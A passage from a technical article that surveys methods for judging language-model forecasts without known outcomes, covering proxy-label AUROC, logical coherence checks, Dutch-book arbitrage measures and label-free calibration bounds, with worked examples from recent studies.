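The legal study also shows why a score should be compared with a simple baseline. A basic statistical model that only counted words scored 0.831, close to GPT-5.5's result and well inside its interval. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier only on grade-school problems, using seven surface features such as the number of words and digits in a solution. On competition problems, it detected Llama 3.1's mistakes better than Llama's own judgment did, 0.771 against 0.696. When the labels come from a later stage, the baseline has to predict those same labels. If the number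 of articles in the prompt predicts the review's verdict almost as well as the first probability does, the two stages may agree mainly because both respond to how much has been written about the topic.

### Checking the labels on resolved cases

The most convincing way to defend a proxy is to test it where the truth is known. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that match lung cancer patients to treatment guidelines. Thirteen oncologists spent more than 130 hours labelling 121 cases. Unell and colleagues also built six proxy benchmarks, two from synthetic patients and four from the models' agreement with themselves or each other. The best of these had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the expert-labelled results. That supports using them to choose between models, but it doesn't mean that any particular label is right. To judge single answers, the researchers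 trained a separate classifier, whose average AUROC was 0.804.

A known subset can be unrepresentative, though. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 comatose patients after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 61.7% of them, so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. Schoeffer and colleagues tried ten ways of filling in the missing labels, from assuming that the doctors were right to polling a panel of experts, and trained a model on each. The ten models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes but often disagreed about the others. For 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put it above 10%.

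Forecasts have the same weakness, in a milder form. Resolved questions are mostly short-range, so a proxy that passes on them could still fail on questions about 2040. But if a proxy fails on questions about next month, there is little reason to trust it on longer-range ones.

### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes an AUROC without ground truth should state:

- who or what supplied the labels, and what a judge could read before deciding
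- what the stages had in common, including the model, the articles and any sight of the earlier probability
- how many cases had each label, and the base rate of real outcomes if anyone knows it
- a 95% interval that treats related cases as a group
- the AUROC of a trivial baseline against the same labels
- the AUROC against outcomes on whatever questions have resolved, with its own interval

All of this fits in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "First-stage probabilities predicted the same model's final verdict with an AUROC of 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89). Both stages used the same articles, and the second saw the first's answer. There were 412 questions, 31% with a yes verdict. The number of articles alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.71. On the 96 questions that have resolved, 35 of them yes, the first-stage probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 against outcomes (0.50 to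 0.74)." A reader who saw only the 0.84 would think the model was a good forecaster. With the rest, they can see that the model mostly agrees with itself, and that its skill at ranking real events could be anywhere from no better than chance to respectable.

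## How are forecasts on related questions tested for coherence?

A coherence check needs no labels, because it tests only whether a model's forecasts on related questions could all come from one probability distribution.

### The rules, with examples

The first section listed five rules from Paleka and colleagues. Each of these invented sets of forecasts breaks one of them.

| Rule | What coherence requires | Forecasts that break it |
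|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 40% that a strike starts by Friday, 70% that none does |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) | 30% that a bill passes before 1 July, 45% that it passes by the end of 30 June |
| Implication | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 30% that France reaches the final, 25% that it reaches the semi-final |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 50% for rain on Saturday, 50% on Sunday, 60% on at least one day, 20% on both |
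| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 50% for an early election, 60% that the opposition wins if there is one, 40% for both |

The and/or rule is the least obvious. The chance of rain on Saturday plus the chance of rain on Sunday must equal the chance of rain on at least one day plus the chance of rain on both, because each sum counts the chance of rain on both days twice. In the example, the two sums are 100% and 80%, so the forecasts break the rule.

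The other five rules are variations on these. Two set upper and lower limits on the forecast for "P and Q" or "P or Q" when the forecaster gives only one of the two. One splits "P or Q" into P and "Q without P", and another extends the conditional rule to three events. The last requires a forecast to equal the weighted average of its conditional versions. If a party has a 50% chance of winning, and a tax rise has an 80% chance if the party wins and a 40% chance if it loses, the forecast for the tax rise must be 60%.

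### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gives a single test for coherence, so there is no need to list every rule that a set of forecasts must obey. Suppose that, for each event, a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, at a price in dollars equal to the stated probability. A Dutch book is a set of these bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, the probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

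One half of the proof is short. If all the probabilities come from one distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution, so every combination of bets breaks even on average. Such a combination can't make a profit in every possible outcome.

An event and its opposite have only two possible outcomes, which we can write as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them. A forecast of 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its opposite is off that line. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. If a forecast lies outside the shape, a flat surface can separate it from every corner, and the slope of that surface gives the stakes for a set of bets that wins against the forecaster in every outcome.

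The theorem works in both directions, so if no Dutch book exists against a set of answers, no further test of the same answers can find any incoherence in them (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Checking rules one at a time doesn't offer this guarantee. Suppose a model gives each of the three candidates in an election a 40% chance. Any two of these chances add up to only 80%, so checking the candidates in pairs reveals no problem. But a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each candidate for 40 cents, with the winner's ticket worth one dollar, and so collect $1.20 and pay out $1.

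### Profit against a logarithmic market maker

A yes-or-no test of coherence is too strict for real forecasters, because almost any set of probabilities they give will be slightly incoherent. We also can't measure incoherence by the total profit a bettor could make at fixed prices. The bettor could repeat a winning bet forever, so an inconsistency of one percentage point would yield unlimited profit, just as one of fifty points would.

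Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by imagining that the forecaster is a logarithmic market maker, a trader who changes the price as others buy and sell. A bettor who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $\ln p_1 - \ln p_0$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p_1) - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

For negation, let $x$ be the forecast for P and $y$ the forecast for its opposite. The bettor moves the two prices to $r$ and $1-r$, so that they add up to one. The profit is then

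$$\ln\frac{r}{x} + \ln\frac{r}{1-y} \;\text{ if P happens}, \qquad \ln\frac{1-r}{1-x} + \ln\frac{1-r}{y} \;\text{ if it does not}$$

Raising $r$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. Solving for $r$ and substituting it back gives

$$V(x, y) = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{x(1-y)} + \sqrt{(1-x)\,y}\right)$$

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477, which add up to 0.9949, so $V$ is 0.0102. The bettor moves the prices to 0.449 and 0.551. If P happens, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first market and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The bettor makes a profit of about 0.01 in both cases.

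Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is 0.01 or more, which for forecasts near 50% allows a gap of almost ten percentage points. A gap a tenth that size yields only about a hundredth of the profit. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51, which should total one, yield 0.0001. The profit from a given gap is larger when a forecast is near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of one by ten points and yield 0.057, more than five times the threshold. This seems right, since a 1% forecast is off by a factor of eleven when the other forecast implies 11%.

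The same approach works for the other rules, though most require a computer to find the best prices. For the conditional rule, the market maker cancels the bet on "Q given P" if P doesn't happen. The early-election forecasts in the table (50%, 60% and 40%) yield a profit of 0.011, so they narrowly fail. Paleka and colleagues use a second measure, which compares the size of a violation with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times.

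### A linear program for all the events at once

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and limit the size of the bets instead. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it, and the measure is

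$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$, the minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest such worst-case profit the bettor can get with stakes that add up to no more than one. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If this maximum is zero, the whole set of forecasts is coherent.

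Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. Suppose a bettor can trade tickets at these prices, each paying a dollar if the return falls in its range. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor receives a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, no money changes hands. The bettor makes a profit of 0.0111 per unit staked in every case.

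The same number is also the smallest amount by which the most-changed forecast has to change to make the set coherent. Here, raising both narrow-range forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the wide-range forecast by the same amount makes the two narrow ones sum to the wide one.

The three forecasts are also exactly 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range and miscounted by two somewhere. If so, this example shows inconsistent counting, and the model may not hold conflicting views about the stock.

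The two measures use different scales. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 on an event and its opposite, the linear program gives 0.05 and the logarithmic market maker gives 0.01. The linear program's result also depends on how many questions the evaluator asks, because adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it. Two models' results are therefore comparable only if both models forecast the same events.

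### Producing thousands of related questions

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed the general framework for such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke even simple rules such as negation. They measured violations differently for each rule, so the scores were hard to combine. Paleka and colleagues later introduced arbitrage profit as a common unit and automated question writing.

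The pipeline starts with ordinary forecasting questions, 242 from Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a model generated from news articles. GPT-4o wrote variants of the news-based questions with the names swapped, to offset the bias of news articles towards things that happened. For example, it turned a question about whether Tesla would complete a software upgrade for 1.5 million vehicles in China into one about Ford in the United States.

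The same model then wrote the related questions, such as the opposite of each question or a combination of two. Random combinations can be absurd, and Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking about SpaceX's value in 2030 on the condition that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. To avoid these, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant the questions were to each other, and only the top 200 for each rule were kept. Another check rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship, for instance because the "opposite" question had slightly different resolution rules. The forecaster then answered each question in a separate query, without seeing the related ones. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each of the ten rules.

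Poor wording can make these tests misleading. If two questions aren't exact opposites, a forecaster may be right to give them probabilities that don't add up to one. The original questions can also be unclear. The title of one sample question in the paper asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but a landing at any time up to the end of 2030 counts under its resolution rules. A model that follows the title in one version of such a question and the rules in another will look incoherent, partly because of the question itself.

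OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed often. These are the shares of checks on which the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01.

| Rule | Questions from platforms | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | 27% | 18% |
| And/or | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |

Forecasts can break the paraphrase rule in two directions, but they break the implication rule only if the first is higher than the second. A forecaster that picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would therefore fail about 84% of the paraphrase checks and 42% of the implication checks. On the platform questions, o1-mini failed about two thirds as often as this random forecaster on both rules, so its low failure rates for implication don't show that it understood implication better.

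The benchmark for 2028 uses the same pipeline. It consists of 900 questions and 3,000 checks built from them. One question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. GPT-4o wrote the questions as if the date were 1 October 2024, to avoid any that already had an answer. Some may have been answered since, which would make the test easier for a model with access to the answers. The questions are public, so developers can also train models on them. Paleka and colleagues describe the benchmark as a working prototype.

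### The stock-market study

Andrews and Sarkar avoided the problem of wording by choosing events whose relationships are exact by construction. They picked two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. The prompt contained the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the models forecast each event in a separate session.

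The study covers 15 models and 365,100 forecasts, but about 95% of the forecasts come from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar chose this model for the detailed experiments partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. It was the most coherent of the 15, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for no more than 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B.

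If the only two forecasts were the probabilities of an event and its opposite, a profit of 0.0021 would mean that they added up to 100.4% or 99.6%, a trivial error for most purposes. A profit of 0.199 would mean a total of about 140% or 60%, which would make the forecasts close to useless.

Averaging five runs of each question removed only a small part of the incoherence, because the errors were mostly systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of its forecasts.

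Average profit was higher when the events had more logical links. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks at once and added 16 events that combined them, such as both falling sharply, it rose by 0.0024. Part of any such increase is automatic, because adding events can't lower the profit. They therefore also compared sets of the same size, each with four events about stock A and four that combined A with B. In the linked sets, the four combined events covered every way in which one of A's events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. Real sets of related questions have constraints of this kind. In the dispersed sets, each combined event belonged to a different event for A, so there was one less equation to satisfy. The profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets than in the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison that combined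 two days instead of two stocks.

### Phone batteries and gut feelings

Andrews and Sarkar repeated the test on the same 14 events after adding short notes to the prompt from the person asking for the forecast, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The two that did the most harm were a statement of optimism about the stock and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting. Such irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold.

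A small shift towards 70% would be enough. Suppose a model would normally give an event 30% and its opposite 70%, and the note moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The first forecast rises to 34% and the second stays at 70%, so they add up to 104%. The guaranteed profit is 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average. Optimism about the stock is harder to dismiss, since the person might know something, but the forecasts should still add up to 100% even if the optimism is justified.

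Useful information didn't always make the forecasts more coherent. Listing how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range did, but telling the model to count the returns itself and then adjust by judgment made the forecasts much less coherent. Both results are consistent with miscounting being an important source of error. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline increased it considerably.

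Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single trading day two, five and ten years later. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the next-day figure, with no clear trend as the date moved later. The longer horizon may not be the cause of the higher profits, because these prompts were also more complicated and included an instruction to assume that the stock would still be listed.

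### Do current models still break the rules?

Other evidence suggests that models easily pass simple checks. On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities models gave to mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the possible winners of a championship, added up to about one. All 21 model versions in their table scored between 0.993 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. A second test used nested outcomes, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 and above $220,000, and measured how often models gave the narrower outcome a probability no higher than that of the wider one. Scores ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5.

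FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) likewise reports that the leading forecasting agents rarely fail such checks outright, but it gives no failure rate. FutureSearch, the company behind the BTF-3 benchmark, focuses more on forecasts that break no rule but still make no sense together. Its example is an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 87.5% chance that it invades Austria.

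FutureSearch measures coherence by having a model review an agent's forecasts on related questions, revise the ones that don't fit together, and record how far they moved. The average change per question ranged from 0.96 percentage points for an agent built on Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5. This method covers much more than the logical rules do, but no theorem supports it, and the result depends on the reviewing model's judgment of what is plausible.

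The stock study also tested Claude Opus 5, along with several versions of GPT-5.6, and found all of them less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. So the disagreement can't come simply from one side testing old models. It more likely comes from how the questions are asked.

The most direct evidence comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which built sets of related events around ForecastBench questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes. Three models forecast the events, first in separate chats and then within one conversation. Ten sets tested each of three requirements: the probabilities of exclusive outcomes must add up to one, an event can't be likelier than one it implies, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Across separate chats, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination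 of model and requirement. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the requirements in three of the 30 sets (10%) and Gemma 4 31B in one. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Gemini's rate runs from about 2% to 27%, but the difference between separate chats and one conversation is too large to be luck.

Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked for forecasts of all 14 events in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared, and the remainder was about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped. But asking about two events that merely overlapped, or had nothing in common, made the forecasts less coherent than asking about each event alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from presenting events in a way that shows how they fit together, and not just from asking about them in the same session.

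Prophet Arena's format makes coherence easier to achieve. A model receives an event and forecasts all the markets within it, so it can see the list of candidates or price levels and make its probabilities consistent. It also sees the market prices, which are already roughly coherent, and could do well by staying close to them. Weak models scored almost as high as strong ones for mutually exclusive outcomes, which suggests that much of the coherence comes from the format.

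Separate sessions are a weaker explanation for FutureSearch's observation, because each forecast there comes from its own long research run. The size of the errors may explain it better. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.0021 counts as a violation in the stock study, but probabilities for an event and its opposite that added up to 100.4% would easily pass the test used by Paleka and colleagues, which allows a total of almost 110% for forecasts near 50%. A person looking for outright failures would probably not notice such a small error. Filbry and colleagues count how often a Dutch book exists, however small its profit, so their high rates for separate chats don't measure how large the errors were.

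Nobody has yet published a comparison of the same current models on the same questions in both formats that reports the size of the violations under both measures. Until someone does, the separate-session results are the better guide for most users because they ask one question at a time, which is why Andrews and Sarkar chose that format. Asking related questions together makes the numbers add up, but the model may give different numbers next time. For example, it might give a merger a 40% chance of going through and a 60% chance of failing in one session, then 70% and 30% in another. Each pair is coherent, but someone who asked about success in the first session and failure in the second would get 40% and 30%, which add up to only 70%.

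## Why can consistent forecasts be miscalibrated, and calibrated forecasts inconsistent?

Suppose a model gives the home team a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of not winning in each of 100 football matches, and the home team wins 50 of them. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so they pass every coherence check and no bettor could guarantee a profit against them. But both outcomes happen half the time, so the calibration error is 0.4 on both questions. The Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

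### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

A forecaster who always says 50% is also coherent about an event and its opposite. Whether this forecaster is calibrated depends on the questions. If the home team wins only 20 of the 100 matches, the forecasts are 30 points too high for wins and 30 points too low for the opposite. But if an evaluator pools each question with its opposite, exactly half the events in the pool happen whatever the results, and the calibration error drops to zero. Good calibration on such a pool is therefore weak evidence of anything. (Other coherence rules do catch this forecaster, who gives three rival candidates 50% each, for a total of 150%.)

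A forecaster can also be certain of one detailed story about the future and take every answer from it. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Every answer is then 0 or 1, and no two conflict, because they all describe the same story. On the 14 events in their stock-market study, a forecaster certain of the wrong range of returns would be right about six events and completely wrong about eight, for a Brier score of 0.57. The arbitrage profit would still be zero, as it would be for a model that had memorized the actual returns. None of the 15 models did that well on arbitrage. Andrews writes that a system can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have beliefs and goals that "could be terrible".

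No coherence check can detect miscalibration, because any coherent set of answers could be right. For any such set, we can imagine a world where events occur with exactly the stated probabilities, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Its answers would be the same in that world as in ours, so we need actual outcomes to check whether it is calibrated here.

Real models also give coherent answers that are wrong. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models puzzles based on short records, such as a news source's past reports. The models estimated the probability of a claim directly. In separate sessions, they estimated how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful and if it is careless. Combining these estimates should give the direct answer. The puzzles were artificial, so Potash could calculate the right probability exactly.

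Potash measured differences in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. When the direct and combined answers agreed to within 0.1, the direct answer still missed the right probability by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model, or roughly five to ten points near 50%. Some of this error is hard to avoid, because some puzzles gave the evidence only in words such as "usually", and even a model that understood those words perfectly might not guess the intended number.

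### Calibrated forecasts that do not add up

The opposite failure is less intuitive. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example in which a forecaster answers two questions about each case, "will A happen?" and "will A fail to happen?". These two kinds of case are equally common:

| Answer for A | Answer for not A | Sum | What happens |
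|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not A |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |

The answers for A are perfect. The answer for "not A" is always 50%, and A fails to happen half the time, so those answers are calibrated too. But the two answers never add up to 100%, so a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.25 per unit staked, more than the 0.199 for the least coherent model in the stock-market study.

Calibrated forecasts can be inconsistent when they are based on different amounts of information. For example, one person who already knows the result might answer whether A will happen, while another who knows only the 50% base rate answers whether A will not happen. Both are calibrated, but their probabilities add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. The first person doesn't need to be certain. If their answers were 0.2 or 0.8, and A happened 20% and 80% of the time in those cases, both people would still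 be calibrated, but their probabilities would add up to 0.7 or 1.3. A language model that searches separately for each question could produce forecasts like these if one search found the key article and the other didn't.

Calibrated answers must still be coherent on average. If the answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the event's frequency. Exactly one of A and "not A" happens each time, so their frequencies add up to one, and so must the average answers. In the example, both averages are 0.5. Kato proves this as a lemma for every rule that involves only sums and inequalities, including the and/or and implication rules from the previous section.

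The lemma doesn't cover the conditional rule, which involves a product. Suppose half the cases have a 20% chance of P and a 10% chance of Q given P, so the chance of both is 2%. In the other half, those chances are 80% and 90%, so the chance of both is 72%. Across all cases, the average chance is 50% for P, 50% for Q given P, and 37% for both, but 50% of 50% is 25%. The averages of perfect forecasts would therefore break the conditional rule, even though the forecasts for each case follow it.

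### What incoherence can prove without outcomes

The lemma also implies that if a model's answers break one of these rules on average, at least some of them must be miscalibrated, which can be shown before the outcomes are known. Suppose the average answers for A and "not A" add up to 1.19. However often A happens, the two averages must be wrong by a total of at least 0.19, or an average of 0.095 per question. The same reasoning works for inequalities, such as the rule that a team can't be more likely to reach the final than the semi-final. If a model gives teams an average probability of 0.8 of reaching the final and 0.2 of reaching the semi-final, its average error over the two questions is at least 0.3.

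*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two forecasters of one event. One says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, for an average of 40%, while the other always says 50%. They can't both be calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster's average must match how often the event happens. If the second forecaster always said 40%, both could be calibrated even though they would be 30 points apart every time.

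Some of a model's incoherence can cancel out when its answers are averaged. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. Each of their 160 test items had exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, ignoring the direction of the error. The average total was 1.054, so most of the incoherence was a consistent lean towards yes. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model that wrote out its probabilities for the same questions, also had an average total of 1.054, but its totals were off by 0.122 on average. Qwen's answers were about twice as incoherent as Jev's, but more of that incoherence cancelled out, so the average totals don't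 prove any more miscalibration in Qwen than in Jev.

Incoherence that cancels on average may still prove something about calibration. How much it proves depends on which cases we group together when we compare forecasts with frequencies. Kato distinguishes three kinds of calibration error. Here, we average each kind over the questions asked about each case.

| Calibration error | The cases it groups together |
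|---|---|
| Mean | All cases |
| Marginal | Cases in which this question got the same answer |
| Joint | Cases in which all the questions got the same answers |

Mean error measures only whether a question's answers are right on average. Marginal error is closest to ordinary ECE with a separate bin for each stated probability, but it scores each question separately before averaging. Joint error is much stricter, because it requires every answer to use the information in all the other answers. In the two-case example above, the mean and marginal errors are zero, but the joint error is 0.25. Anyone who sees that the answer for A is 0 should put 100% on "not A", so the forecast of 50% is off by 0.5, while the forecast for A is off by 0.

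Finer groups can only make the measured error larger or leave it unchanged, so the joint error is at least as large as the marginal error, which is at least as large as the mean error. Each has a label-free lower bound, the smallest error that any possible set of outcomes would leave. For an event and its opposite, two of the bounds have simple formulas, in which a bar means an average over cases:

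$$\text{mean bound} = \tfrac12\,\Bigl|\,\overline{F(A)} + \overline{F(\text{not }A)} - 1\,\Bigr|$$

$$\text{joint bound} = \tfrac12\;\overline{\bigl|\,F(A) + F(\text{not }A) - 1\,\bigr|}$$

The joint bound is the average distance from coherence, that is, the smallest average change per question that would make each pair add up to one. The marginal bound is somewhere between the two, and finding it generally requires solving a linear program.

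Kato also shows that each bound is the profit of a bettor who trades up to one ticket per question, again counting each case at its worst possible result. For the joint bound, the bettor may base the stakes on all the answers, as in the Dutch books of the previous section. For the marginal bound, the stake on a question may depend only on the answer to that question. For the mean bound, the bettor fixes all the stakes in advance.

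Such a guaranteed profit proves a marginal error because it can't exceed the bettor's average profit against the real outcomes, which can't exceed the marginal error. For example, if an event happens 60% of the time when the forecast for a question is 70%, a bettor who sees only that forecast can make at most 10 cents per ticket on average by betting against it. Kato proves that, when the answers take finitely many values, the best such bettor makes exactly as much as the lower bound, so no other method can prove a larger marginal error from the same answers.

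### Four cases, three bounds

Kato separates the three bounds with an example small enough to work by hand. It adds two kinds of case to the two above, and all four are equally common.

| Answer for A | Answer for not A | Sum | Distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/8 |

Both questions have an average answer of 1/2, so the averages are coherent and the mean bound is 0. The joint bound is 3/16, the average of the last column.

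For the marginal bound, suppose that A happens exactly when the answer for A is 1. The answers for A are then perfect. "Not A" happens in half the cases where its answer is 1/2, so those answers are calibrated too. But it always happens when its answer is 3/4 and never when it is 1/4, which leaves a gap of 1/4 in half the cases. The marginal error is therefore 1/8 for "not A" and 0 for A, so the average error can be as small as 1/16.

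A betting strategy shows that the average sure profit can't be smaller than 1/16 of a dollar per question. The bettor buys A at a price of 0 and sells it at 1, buys "not A" at 3/4 and sells it at 1/4, and doesn't bet on "not A" at 1/2. In the third case, the bettor buys both tickets for 75 cents and collects a dollar. In the fourth, the bettor sells both for $1.25 and pays out a dollar. Both cases give a sure profit of 25 cents, or 1/8 of a dollar per question. In the first two cases, the bettor trades only A and breaks even at worst. The average over the four cases is 1/16, so the marginal bound is exactly 1/16.

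The first two cases look even more profitable, since each pair's total is 50 cents away from one dollar. To collect that profit, the bettor would have to buy "not A" in the first case and sell it in the second, but its price is 1/2 in both, so the bettor can't use that price alone to tell which case it is.

An auditor who reported the average distance from coherence as the marginal calibration error would therefore claim 3/16, but without outcomes, one can conclude from the answers only that the error is at least 1/16. The actual error could be much larger than either figure. It would be 11/16 if A happened exactly when the answer for A was 0.

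### What a bound leaves open

A bound of zero means that the answers don't refute good calibration, but it isn't evidence for it. Kato illustrates this with a fair die. Asked which face will come up, the model picks one at random and gives it 83%, with 3.4% for each of the others. Asked about each face separately, it gives a probability of one in six. The 83% is far too high, but the marginal bound is zero because the answers are logically compatible with a world in which the model's chosen face comes up 83% of the time. Ruling out that world takes knowledge of dice, which the logical relations between the questions don't supply.

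Even a positive bound can't be used to track how the error changes over time. In one of Kato's simulations, a forecaster gave A and "not A" the same probability in every case. Kato changed how the outcomes depended on the answers, which moved the true marginal error from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45. A label-free bound stayed at 0.24 throughout, because the answers hadn't changed.

Inconsistent answers also don't show which question the error is in. Suppose a model always gives 80% for A and 80% for "not A". Neither answer proves an error by itself, because the event it forecasts may happen 80% of the time. Together they prove an average error of at least 30 points. But if A happens 80% of the time, the first answer is perfect and the second is 60 points too high, while if A happens 20% of the time, the reverse is true. Kato proves that asking more questions never raises the error we can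 prove for one particular question, unless we assume something about the others. Kong and colleagues assume that one of their two forecasters is calibrated. In their example, that would mean the event happens 50% of the time and the other forecaster is 10 points too low on average.

Potash's results show that it would be risky to guess which of two inconsistent answers is wrong. When a model's direct and combined answers differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, their errors had to total at least 0.5, but which answer was worse depended on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers had an average error of 1.68, against 1.25 for its combined answers. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were more accurate than its combined ones, with an average error of 0.89 against 1.41. GLM 5.3's two answers were about equally wrong. The samples are small (25 to 32 answers per model), and Potash could make the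 comparison only because the right probabilities were known.

Sometimes, however, we can trace the error to a group of questions. In Li and colleagues' test, Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label is right for each item, so a third of the labels were right, but Jev gave each label a probability of 38% on average. As a group, these answers were almost five points too high, whatever the right labels were. This still doesn't show which of the three probabilities was too high on any particular item.

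The exact marginal bound can also jump when the answers barely change. Suppose that, in the two-case example, the answer for "not A" is 0.496 when the answer for A is 0, and 0.504 when it is 1. Each case now has a different answer for "not A", so the 50-50 mixture that made the 0.5 forecasts calibrated is gone, and the marginal bound rises from 0 to 0.252. Rounding to two decimal places turns both answers into 0.50 and returns the bound to 0.

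To fix this, Kato lets the bettor's stakes change only gradually with the price. If a stake can change by at most 0.02 tickets for each cent of price, the bound in this example is about 0.002, so rounding hardly matters. Kato proves that the smoothed bound is positive whenever the exact one is, but it can be far smaller, so the proof is weaker and may take many more cases to establish.

### A test on four classifiers

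Kato also tested the method on four real systems, and preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data for it. The systems were Jev; Eikos-4B, an open-weight decision model; Qwen3.5-4B, the general language model that Eikos-4B was built from; and DeBERTa, an older kind of text classifier. They sorted news articles into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For each text, a system chose among all the categories and also judged, for each one, whether it applied and whether it did not. For the encyclopedia entries, it also judged five combinations of categories, such as "an animal or a plant". Kato uses "certificate" to mean a lower bound that holds at a stated confidence level.

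All seven certificates in the main analysis were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. If the texts are independent draws from one population, all seven hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Kato also used the correct labels to estimate the actual marginal error.

| System | Texts | Certificate, without labels | Error estimated from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
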